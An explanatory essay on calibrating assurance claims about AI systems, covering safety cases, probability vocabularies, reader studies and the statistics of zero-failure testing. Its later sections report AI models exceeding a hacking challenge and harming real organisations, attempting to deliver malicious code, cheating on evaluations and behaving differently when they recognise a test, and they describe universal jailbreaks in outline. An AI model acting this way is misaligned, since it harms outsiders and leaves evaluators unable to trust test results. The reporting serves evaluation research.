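# Calibrated language for assurance claims about AI systems

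## Assurance claims and the documents that carry them

An assurance claim is a statement, made for other people to rely on, that a system has some property such as safety, accuracy or security. Examples are "This model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon" and "Our chatbot gives correct tax advice". AI developers make such claims, as do vendors who build products on their models and auditors who examine the models or products. A claim is calibrated when its strength matches the evidence behind it. Safety engineers, financial auditors and makers of medical devices have spent decades working on conventions for calibrating claims, but the conventions for AI are new and differ from company to company.

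Wording matters because the people who rely on a claim seldom see the evidence behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but the indicators had changed, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Companies tended to publish test results without explaining how they ran the tests or giving enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers.

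Some of the secrecy is legitimate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers withhold some details of how a model might assist a weapons programme because publishing them could help someone misuse it, and that much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. More openness would therefore not solve the problem. A reader of the public material often cannot tell under what conditions a test took place, whether its result carries over to ordinary use, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. The buyer has only the company's claim to go on and, if it is worded too strongly, may not find out until something fails.

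### Four kinds of document

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, and regulators and approving officials read it before deciding whether the system may go into operation. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met it. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the review pointed out that safety cases can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues also concede that critics still find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

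AI developers have borrowed the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the safety case as a way for a developer to explain why a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI versions leave out much of the method. In aviation, engineers develop the case alongside the system, from first design to retirement, whereas the AI versions mostly argue at the end, from tests that found nothing dangerous. Aviation engineers do not treat test flights without a crash as enough to show that an aircraft is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, moves the decision earlier, into training. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and it treats full safety cases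 as a goal to work towards.

Developers also report this work publicly in model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document on a model's uses, test results and limits, while a system card is a longer report on a frontier model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The developer writes both, and anyone may read them, including customers choosing a model, researchers, and journalists questioning its release. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) notes that such documents do not verify a model's safety. It proposes grading the quality of the document separately from confidence in the evidence, since a well-organized card may rest on tests that no outsider can inspect. Developers also publish related documents to address legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit new Californian and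 European rules. The Californian law requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, as CIO Dive reported.

Vendor documentation is a looser category that includes product pages, manuals, and a supplier's answers to a buyer's procurement questions. Customers use it to decide whether to buy and which human checks to drop. Many vendors build on another company's model, so they may be relying on that company's card. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a typical example from a firm that promises "a person approves every external email" when describing its agent (a program that acts on its own, here by emailing documents).

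An audit report comes from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor state the scope of the audit and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Investors, insurers and customers, who must decide whether to put money into the company or its products, would get a summary that the auditor attests is fair. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. That has begun to change. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

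Claims tend to get shorter as they move between these documents. Samadi warns that a serious evaluation can become weak public evidence once someone compresses it into language that hides the uncertainty.

### The five parts of a claim

An assurance claim has five parts. The system is what the claim is about, and the property is what the writer attributes to it. The scope is the system version, uses, users and conditions the claim covers. The strength is how much the wording commits the writer to, and the remaining doubt is what the evidence leaves open.

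A company might test a program that reads leases and then write: "The lease reader, version 2.1, found the termination clause in 188 of 200 typed English leases. We have not tried it on scanned pages." The company could overstate any one part of this statement without changing the rest.

| Part | What the test supports | The same part overstated |
|---|---|---|
| System | The lease reader | "Our property software found the termination clause in 188 of 200 leases." |
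| Property | Finds termination clauses | "The lease reader spots legal risks." |
| Scope | Version 2.1, typed English leases | "The lease reader finds termination clauses in contracts." |
| Strength | Found 188 of 200 | "The lease reader always finds the termination clause." |
| Remaining doubt | Nobody has tried scanned pages | "Testing is complete." |

Overstating the system by accident is easy, because developers usually test a model while customers use a product. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) points out that a language model that scores well on a benchmark may go into a product alongside a tool that moves money and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The benchmark score is no evidence about the tool or the approval step. This observation does not depend on Srivastava's evaluation framework, which is an untested proposal.

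Safety is probably the property most often overstated. Zhao argues that "Our agent is safe" cannot be checked as it stands because nobody has specified what would count for or against it. The promise about emails looks much better but still needs heavy revision. Zhao rewrites it as the claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March, the message complied with version 3 of a named policy. That policy requires a signed-in person to have first approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The new version covers only March, excludes emails without attachments, and lets one approval cover a whole batch, so it may cover less than a customer who relied on the original expected.

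The scope of an assurance claim can also become outdated, because a developer can change a filter, add a tool or swap the underlying model without renaming the product. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For robots and other machines that act in the physical world, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim specify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable level of risk.

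The strength of a claim depends partly on its grammar. "Found 188 of 200" reports a test result, "finds" makes a prediction, and "always finds" is close to a guarantee. Strength also combines two different things, likelihood (how probable an event is) and confidence (how well the evidence and argument support the claim). The choice of words can affect real decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Either "the models can help" or "the models cannot help" would have gone beyond that evidence.

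Remaining doubt is the part of an assurance claim that writers most easily leave out, because they can do so without saying anything false. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) guards against this by giving every claim a field for its limitation, which states what the claim does not establish. One of its examples is a record of a human approval, sealed with a digital fingerprint time-stamped by a third party. The seal supports the claim that the record still matches the version the organisation committed to, but it does not establish that the person had read what they approved.

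Other writers divide claims into different parts. Zhao requires a policy, the actions and period covered, records from named writers and a rule for deciding. Samadi lists six elements, including the threat and the decision that follows. Both lists include the evidence. The five parts above leave it out because readers need to check each part against it.

### Overclaims, false claims and lies

An overclaim is a claim stronger or broader than its evidence supports, whether or not it later proves true. If the company announces that its lease reader works on French leases without having tested it on any, it has overclaimed, even if a test a year later shows that the reader works well on them.

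A false claim does not fit the facts, and even a careful writer can make one. Suppose the lawyer who marked the 200 answers made some mistakes, and the true figure was 180. The company that reported 188 in good faith, after reasonable checks, made a false claim without overclaiming. A speaker lies when they say something they believe is untrue and want others to accept it, as when the company knows about the twelve misses and writes that there were none.

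Distinguishing overclaims from falsehoods and lies is useful because a critic can identify an overclaim by comparing the claim with the evidence, before anything has gone wrong. Showing that a claim is false requires the facts, and showing that it is a lie requires knowing what the speaker believed. In Zhao's invented email case, nobody can check whether one message was approved because a storage migration destroyed the relevant log. A firm that insists a person approved that message has overclaimed, even though the claim may well be true.

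A true finding can become an overclaim when other people use it. For example, an auditor may correctly report that a company's main product is well controlled while a riskier internal tool goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues observe that such a finding, though true, misleads once someone treats it as representative of the whole company.

Understating what a system can do also carries risks. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases in which researchers described language systems as weaker than they were. In a 2017 study of reading comprehension, the best system scored 81 on ordinary passages and 39 on passages altered to mislead it. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages, yet papers kept citing the old result as a fact about current technology. Bowman worried about credibility, because an operator who can see that a system works will stop listening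 to the people who said it did not, even when they correctly warn that it is doing harm.

Bowman was writing about researchers, but vendors also underclaim, usually through disclaimers. "Results may contain errors" is true of every program that reads leases. A customer cannot learn from it whether the program misses 6% of termination clauses or 60%, and so cannot judge how much checking to pay for.

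### The triage assistant

In a hypothetical example that combines these problems, a vendor sells hospitals a triage assistant, a program that reads emergency department notes and flags patients whose condition is an emergency. The vendor tested the assistant on 600 emergency cases from two hospitals, all with notes in English, and it missed none. The vendor now wants to write, "The assistant does not miss emergencies."

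The vendor truthfully reports 600 out of 600, which is a good result. Arithmetic can show how low a miss rate it establishes, but a safety engineer, a financial auditor and a medical device maker would each word that finding differently. The hospital manager deciding whether to buy the assistant will probably see only the vendor's sentence, as will the nurse deciding during a night shift whether to reread the notes the assistant did not flag.

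## Probability words and how readers understand them

The vendor of the triage assistant could soften "does not miss emergencies" to "is very unlikely to miss an emergency". However, the vendor and the hospital manager may take "very unlikely" to mean quite different probabilities without realizing that they disagree.

### What calibration means

Someone who makes many forecasts is calibrated if, for every probability *p* they use, the events they assign that probability happen a fraction *p* of the time. In symbols, P(event | forecast = *p*) = *p*.

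Suppose an engineer forecasts whether each of 60 software fixes will last a month. She gives 40 of them a 90% chance and the other 20 a 60% chance. If 36 of the 40 and 12 of the 20 last, she is calibrated. If only 28 of the 40 last, she is overconfident, because only 70% of the fixes she gave a 90% chance lasted. Small gaps are weak evidence of miscalibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would often see 34 or 38 fixes last instead of 36 by chance.

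Calibration does not guarantee that a forecast is useful. A colleague who gave all 60 fixes an 80% chance of lasting would also be calibrated, because 48 of them lasted, but his forecasts would not help anyone choose which fixes to recheck. Without help, most people are not even calibrated. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident when compared with what happened.

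Nobody can run this check on a single claim such as "catastrophic risk from this model is very low". Suppose one company puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and a rival, assessing the same model, puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe occurs, the evidence favours the first company's estimate by only 1.1 to 1, because it gave that outcome 99% and the rival gave it 90%. A catastrophe would favour the rival's estimate by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm. Pooling results from many models would help if the models were alike, but each new model may differ from the last in ways that affect the risk.

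A reader can check the company's record on smaller predictions whose outcomes become known, such as whether a safeguard will withstand a week of attacks, although skill at those may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Alternatively, the reader can compare the wording with the evidence available when the claim was written, which is what "calibrated" means for an assurance claim. Climate scientists instead call language "calibrated" when each term has an agreed meaning, and a writer can use every term correctly and still make bad forecasts.

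### Three official vocabularies

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who served on the board that drafted the estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had meant. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

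Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numbers to probability words. They began with eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they started again with a chart of five bands. They reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody can assign odds. Writers were to use it without an adjective, which ruled out "serious possibility". Some colleagues liked the chart, others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary.

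*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually known as ICD 203, requires intelligence analysts to use seven likelihood terms or a parallel set of synonyms. Five years earlier, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a different seven-term scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

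| Kent's chart | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| (no term) | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
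| (no term) | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

An intelligence analyst using ICD 203 would call a 15% risk "very unlikely", but a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would not. The IPCC's terms also overlap, so "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, while ICD 203's bands meet only at their edges.

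None of the three scales includes "very low" as a likelihood, so a developer's phrase such as "very low but not negligible" has no agreed range. In the IPCC's guidance, "very low" is a level of confidence, so a climate scientist could take it as an admission that the evidence is weak. The scales are also coarse at the bottom. The IPCC's lowest band runs from zero to 1%, so a one-in-a-hundred risk and a one-in-a-million risk get the same name. The difference between them hardly matters if the risk is a missed clause in a lease, but if it is a catastrophe, the difference could determine whether anyone should release the system.

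### Likelihood and confidence

The same likelihood can be stated with different levels of confidence. A person tossing an ordinary coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with very high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign minister might also give a 50% chance that she will resign by spring, but with almost no basis for it. The IPCC's guidance tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

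Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts may not state a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They cannot write, for example, "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", which a hurried reader might remember as "high" or as "unlikely". The triage vendor would need two sentences: "The assistant is very unlikely to miss an emergency. Our confidence in this is low, because we tested it at only two hospitals." The directive does not define the levels of confidence, and analysts and agencies have distinguished between them inconsistently, according to a research note from NIU, the US National Intelligence University.

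The IPCC asks its authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to judge their confidence on a five-level scale from very low to very high. No formula converts the ratings into a confidence level, but authors must publish an explanation of their judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading the levels as probabilities, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other number. Authors should normally give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence unstated. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings.

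This rule would be hard on AI developers because much of the evidence about catastrophic risk from a new model is indirect, and experts disagree about how to interpret it. A company that followed the IPCC's guidance would probably have to replace "very unlikely" with "limited evidence, low agreement". That would be less reassuring but more useful to a regulator, who could then ask what evidence was missing.

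Climate scientists have not found the system easy to use either. *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the IPCC kept its 2010 framework despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

### What readers make of the words

An official definition helps only if readers know it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the IPCC's authors had intended. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term. One saw the official range and the other saw a narrower one.

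Readers' best estimates fell outside the official range 53% of the time when the sentence contained no numbers, and 41% of the time when it did. A quarter of readers took "very likely", which officially means more than 90%, to mean less than 70%. The typical reading of "very unlikely", officially under 10%, was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. The experiment may exaggerate how badly readers misunderstand low-probability terms, because the researchers had reworded several sentences, and three of the six low-probability ones contained a double negative that may have confused some readers.

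*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the official range beside the word roughly doubled the share of estimates inside that range for the extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". The gains for "unlikely" and "likely" were smaller, and even with the range printed, most estimates fell outside it.

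*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in an earlier study of IPCC terms, people who had only a link to the table of definitions opened it about one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using the ICD 203 terms in sentences from US intelligence reports, and measured how far each reader's numerical range for a term overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% when the numbers followed the word in brackets. A clickable table and a pop-up note made little difference. The 66% is not comparable with the IPCC results, because the measure is different and readers could score well by copying the numbers in brackets. The results still imply that a glossary at the back of a system card will not be enough to convey what the terms mean.

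Another remedy is to change the definitions to suit the readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) observe that official vocabularies vary greatly and that few of their makers have tested them. The researchers derived probability ranges from the way people use the words. According to Budescu, about 40% of estimates from Australian and British readers matched these ranges, while 26% matched the IPCC's.

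Safety claims mostly concern low probabilities, where the choice of words affects more than the number readers infer. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Readers gave "unlikely" and "a small probability" similar numerical values but drew different conclusions. In one experiment, 802 people in Britain read a projection about global warming reaching 3°C. Those told it was "unlikely" guessed that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The effect was weaker for outcomes more extreme than readers already expected.

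"Unlikely" also leads many people to think of things that never happen. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which this tendency persisted with "unlikely (20% chance)" but not with "20% chance (unlikely)". Putting the number first is probably safer when a company warns about a rare and serious failure.

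### Whether stating doubt costs trust

Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a number about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only the number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

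Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 with no stated uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, but a second experiment did not repeat that result.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source. A further study of 2,309 people in Britain found similarly small effects for forecasts of deaths. Vague admissions of doubt could reduce trust in both the number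 and its source. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

These readers were judging public statistics, and they might judge a vendor's claims more harshly. But the results give companies little reason to prefer "results may contain errors" to a figure with a range, because statements like that disclaimer reduced trust the most.

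### The hair examiners

Forensic hair comparison shows the risk of letting experts choose their own words. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and told juries their findings. Examiners could show that two hairs looked alike, but nobody had the data to work out how many other people's hair would have looked the same.

In April 2015 the FBI and the Justice Department, together with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, announced interim results from a review of cases from before 2000. The reviewers examined 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped the prosecution, and found statements that went beyond the science in 257 of them, or 96%. In 35 of the cases the defendant had been sentenced to death, and 33 of those contained errors.

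Some examiners told the jury or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Others gave a probability for the match without valid data, or cited the thousands of hairs they had examined as if that experience established their error rate. These statements were overclaims whether or not the defendant was guilty, so the 96% is not a rate of wrongful conviction.

In 2018 the Justice Department began issuing uniform language for its examiners, first for fingerprints and later for other fields, including hair. The fingerprint rules bar examiners from claiming that a print came from one source to the exclusion of all others, or that the method is infallible. Examiners also may not cite the number of examinations they have performed as a measure of accuracy, and they may use the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" only when a judge or the law requires it.

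The rules mainly prohibit certain phrases, whereas Kent's chart attached numbers to words. A ban is quick to apply and easy to enforce, but it cannot supply a missing error rate. A fingerprint examiner may still report a "source identification", which a juror will hear as close to certainty. An AI company that stopped writing "safe" and "cannot" would have the same problem if it had no measurements to report instead.

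### The objection about false precision

Kent called his opponents the "poets". One of them replied that Kent was using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The complaint is serious because a number can make a guess look like a measurement. The hair examiners who gave juries invented probabilities did this, and a developer who writes "under 1%" after an afternoon's discussion would be doing something similar.

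Vague words do not solve the problem. The members of Kent's board had numbers in mind, from 20% to 80%, but the phrase "a serious possibility" kept them from noticing that they disagreed. A wide range shows the imprecision openly, and a reader can dispute it. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave narrower estimates when the printed range was narrower, which suggests that people notice its width. But when van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, readers did not see the figure as any less certain. A range probably needs a comparison beside it, such as the usual margin for that kind of test.

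The trust experiments also show how a company could abuse a fixed scale. If giving a range reduces readers' trust only slightly, a company with weak evidence has an incentive to publish one. Putting the number beside the word therefore makes sense for failures that recur, such as missed emergencies, because later counts can show that an estimate was wrong. A one-off catastrophe can't be checked this way, so it seems better to withhold a likelihood when the evidence is thin, as the IPCC does, or to use "possible" without a number, as Kent did.

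## What a test result allows one to say

The triage vendor tested its assistant on 600 emergencies and found no misses. "We found no evidence that the assistant misses emergencies" is true, but it would also be true if the vendor had tested three cases, or none. "We found evidence that the assistant rarely misses emergencies" is a stronger claim, because it requires a test that would probably have turned up misses if the assistant often made them.

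A small test can easily miss bad behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the challenge in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, evaluators who ran the challenge only five times would have had a 31% chance of never seeing this behaviour. They could then have truthfully reported that they had no evidence of it.

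The same problem affects searches of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for other tests in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents, but the scan had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second search is stronger evidence that there were no others as serious, because it covered far more transcripts and found every known incident.

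### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose the assistant misses each emergency with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* emergencies without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean run is very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

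(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is often called the rule of three. For the triage assistant, the rule gives 3/600, or 0.5%. If the hospitals that buy the assistant see 100,000 real emergencies a year, the test result is compatible with up to about 500 misses a year.

The 0.5% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate could be far lower. But the test cannot distinguish a very good assistant from a perfect one. An assistant that misses one emergency in a thousand would have about a 55% chance of catching all 600 test cases, and it would still miss about 100 patients a year.

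The 95% attached to such a bound means that if many evaluators calculated bounds this way, at most about one in 20 would get a bound below the true rate. It is not the probability that this assistant's rate is below 0.5%, which also depends on what one believed about the rate before the test. Someone who initially thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would put that probability at almost exactly 95%. The 95% also applies only if the test was sound, so it is much narrower than confidence in the claim as a whole.

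A single miss changes the result considerably. The equation must then include the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7/*n*.

| Misses in 600 cases | Upper bound on miss rate | Possible misses per 100,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 790 |
| 2 | 1.05% | 1,050 |

To lower the bound to 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 cases without a miss, or about 4,700 if it planned the test to allow one miss. A bound of one in a million would take three million cases without a miss, so testing alone cannot support claims about very rare disasters.

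The approximation fails for small numbers, but the original equation still works. Anthropic's second search found all four incidents the company already knew about. Solving (1 − *p*)^4 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 53% on the miss rate, so this result cannot rule out a search that misses half of all such incidents.

### What the bound assumes

The bound covers only the kind of cases that the evaluators sampled. The vendor's 600 cases came from two hospitals, with notes in English. They provide little evidence of how well the assistant would work at a third hospital that uses different abbreviations. For claims about other hospitals, the sample size is two, and two clean results cannot rule out problems at up to 78% of hospitals.

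How the vendor picked the cases also matters. If it searched for patients whom doctors had diagnosed as emergencies that night, the sample leaves out the emergencies they missed. Those are probably the hardest cases, and the ones for which a hospital would most want the assistant.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a related distinction for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on those particular questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST wants evaluators to specify which one they are reporting.

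It is easy to overestimate how independent test runs are. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in none of 300 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none of 500. If all the runs were independent, the rule of three would give upper bounds of 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. But the researchers used only 100 scenarios, running each three times with Opus 5.5 and five times with GPT-5.5. If a model always behaves the same way in the same scenario, the repeats add no information and the bound for both models is 3%.

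Survey statisticians have a rough formula for such cases:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For Opus 5.5, *m* is 3, and the effective number of runs is between 100 and 300. For a given *ρ* above 0, larger groups reduce the effective number more. If each of the two hospitals supplied 300 triage cases, a *ρ* of just 0.01 would make the 600 cases equivalent to about 150. The bound would rise to 2%, or 2,000 misses a year.

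The system must also stay the same, which is hard to guarantee if the vendor builds on another company's model. Chan noted in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that OpenAI's models often received updates without much announcement.

If the vendor finds three misses, fixes them and runs the same 600 cases again, a clean result shows mainly that the fixes worked on those three. Fresh cases solve this only if the vendor reports every attempt. Suppose it tries 20 versions, each of which misses 0.5% of emergencies. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean run on 600 fresh cases, so there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean run. Outside testers can prevent some of these problems by keeping the cases secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

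Finally, the conclusion depends on how reliably the grader detects failures. If the grader of the vendor's test catches only half of them, 600 apparently clean results support a bound of 1%, not 0.5%. Grading errors can also overstate a model's abilities. A grader who checks only the final answer may credit a model with a skill it did not use, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Many evaluators now use language models as graders. Järviniemi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 classify every result, including its own, so their findings depend on how accurately it did so.

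### Attackers do not sample at random

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from a large collection, and it refuses them all. The upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is 0.1%. That bound assumes random choice, but someone who wants help with a crime will reword a refused request until a version works, then reuse that wording and perhaps publish it.

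In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. An evaluator could send random requests for years without finding one, but for an attacker who has one, the safeguards' failure rate may be close to 100%.

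A claim about resistance to attack should therefore report who attacked the system, for how long, with what access, and what they found. "Ten specialists spent 200 hours and found no universal jailbreak" is informative, but it does not give a numerical bound like 3/*n*. More hours strengthen the claim only if the attackers keep trying new ideas, and nobody can calculate how much better next year's attackers will be.

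### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure proves only that it did not succeed that time, with those instructions, tools and resources. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do. If elicitation was weak, "the model cannot do this" is an overclaim.

Simple changes to how a model is tested can affect its score. Chan found that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a well-known exam when OpenAI prompted it to work through problems in steps, and 87.2% when tested in the same way as the models it was compared with. That gap hardly matters on a general knowledge exam, but an agent that works for hours has much more room to improve, so a test that stops it after one hour doesn't show what it could do in ten. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changed both the measured capability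 of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

The choice of statistics can also hide an ability. Chan argues that OpenAI found no significant effect of GPT-4 on people's ability to plan a biological weapon only because it treated five steps of one task as unrelated tests, which set a stricter significance threshold for each. Whether or not Chan is right, readers tend to take "no statistically significant effect" as "no effect", when it often means that the study was too small to detect one.

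A claim that a system cannot do something is more convincing if the evaluators tried harder to elicit the ability than any likely user would, and if further effort had stopped raising the score. Both are matters of judgement, and official guidance on them is of little help. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of government testing bodies, covers experiments on elicitation but excludes the interpretation of results.

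### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it, whereas emergency patients do not change their behaviour because a vendor is testing its software.

In the October 2026 study, the newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5. But they were also much more likely to reason that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

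Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed a real person was at the other end. But this is a weak excuse, because Mythos 5 wrongly described its real targets as simulated during the July incident. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

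Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered an attack in this study, but that result is less reassuring about GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, and the main reasons it gave for stopping were practical obstacles, so it might go further where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 never got as far as developing an attack, and when it held back, it mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task.

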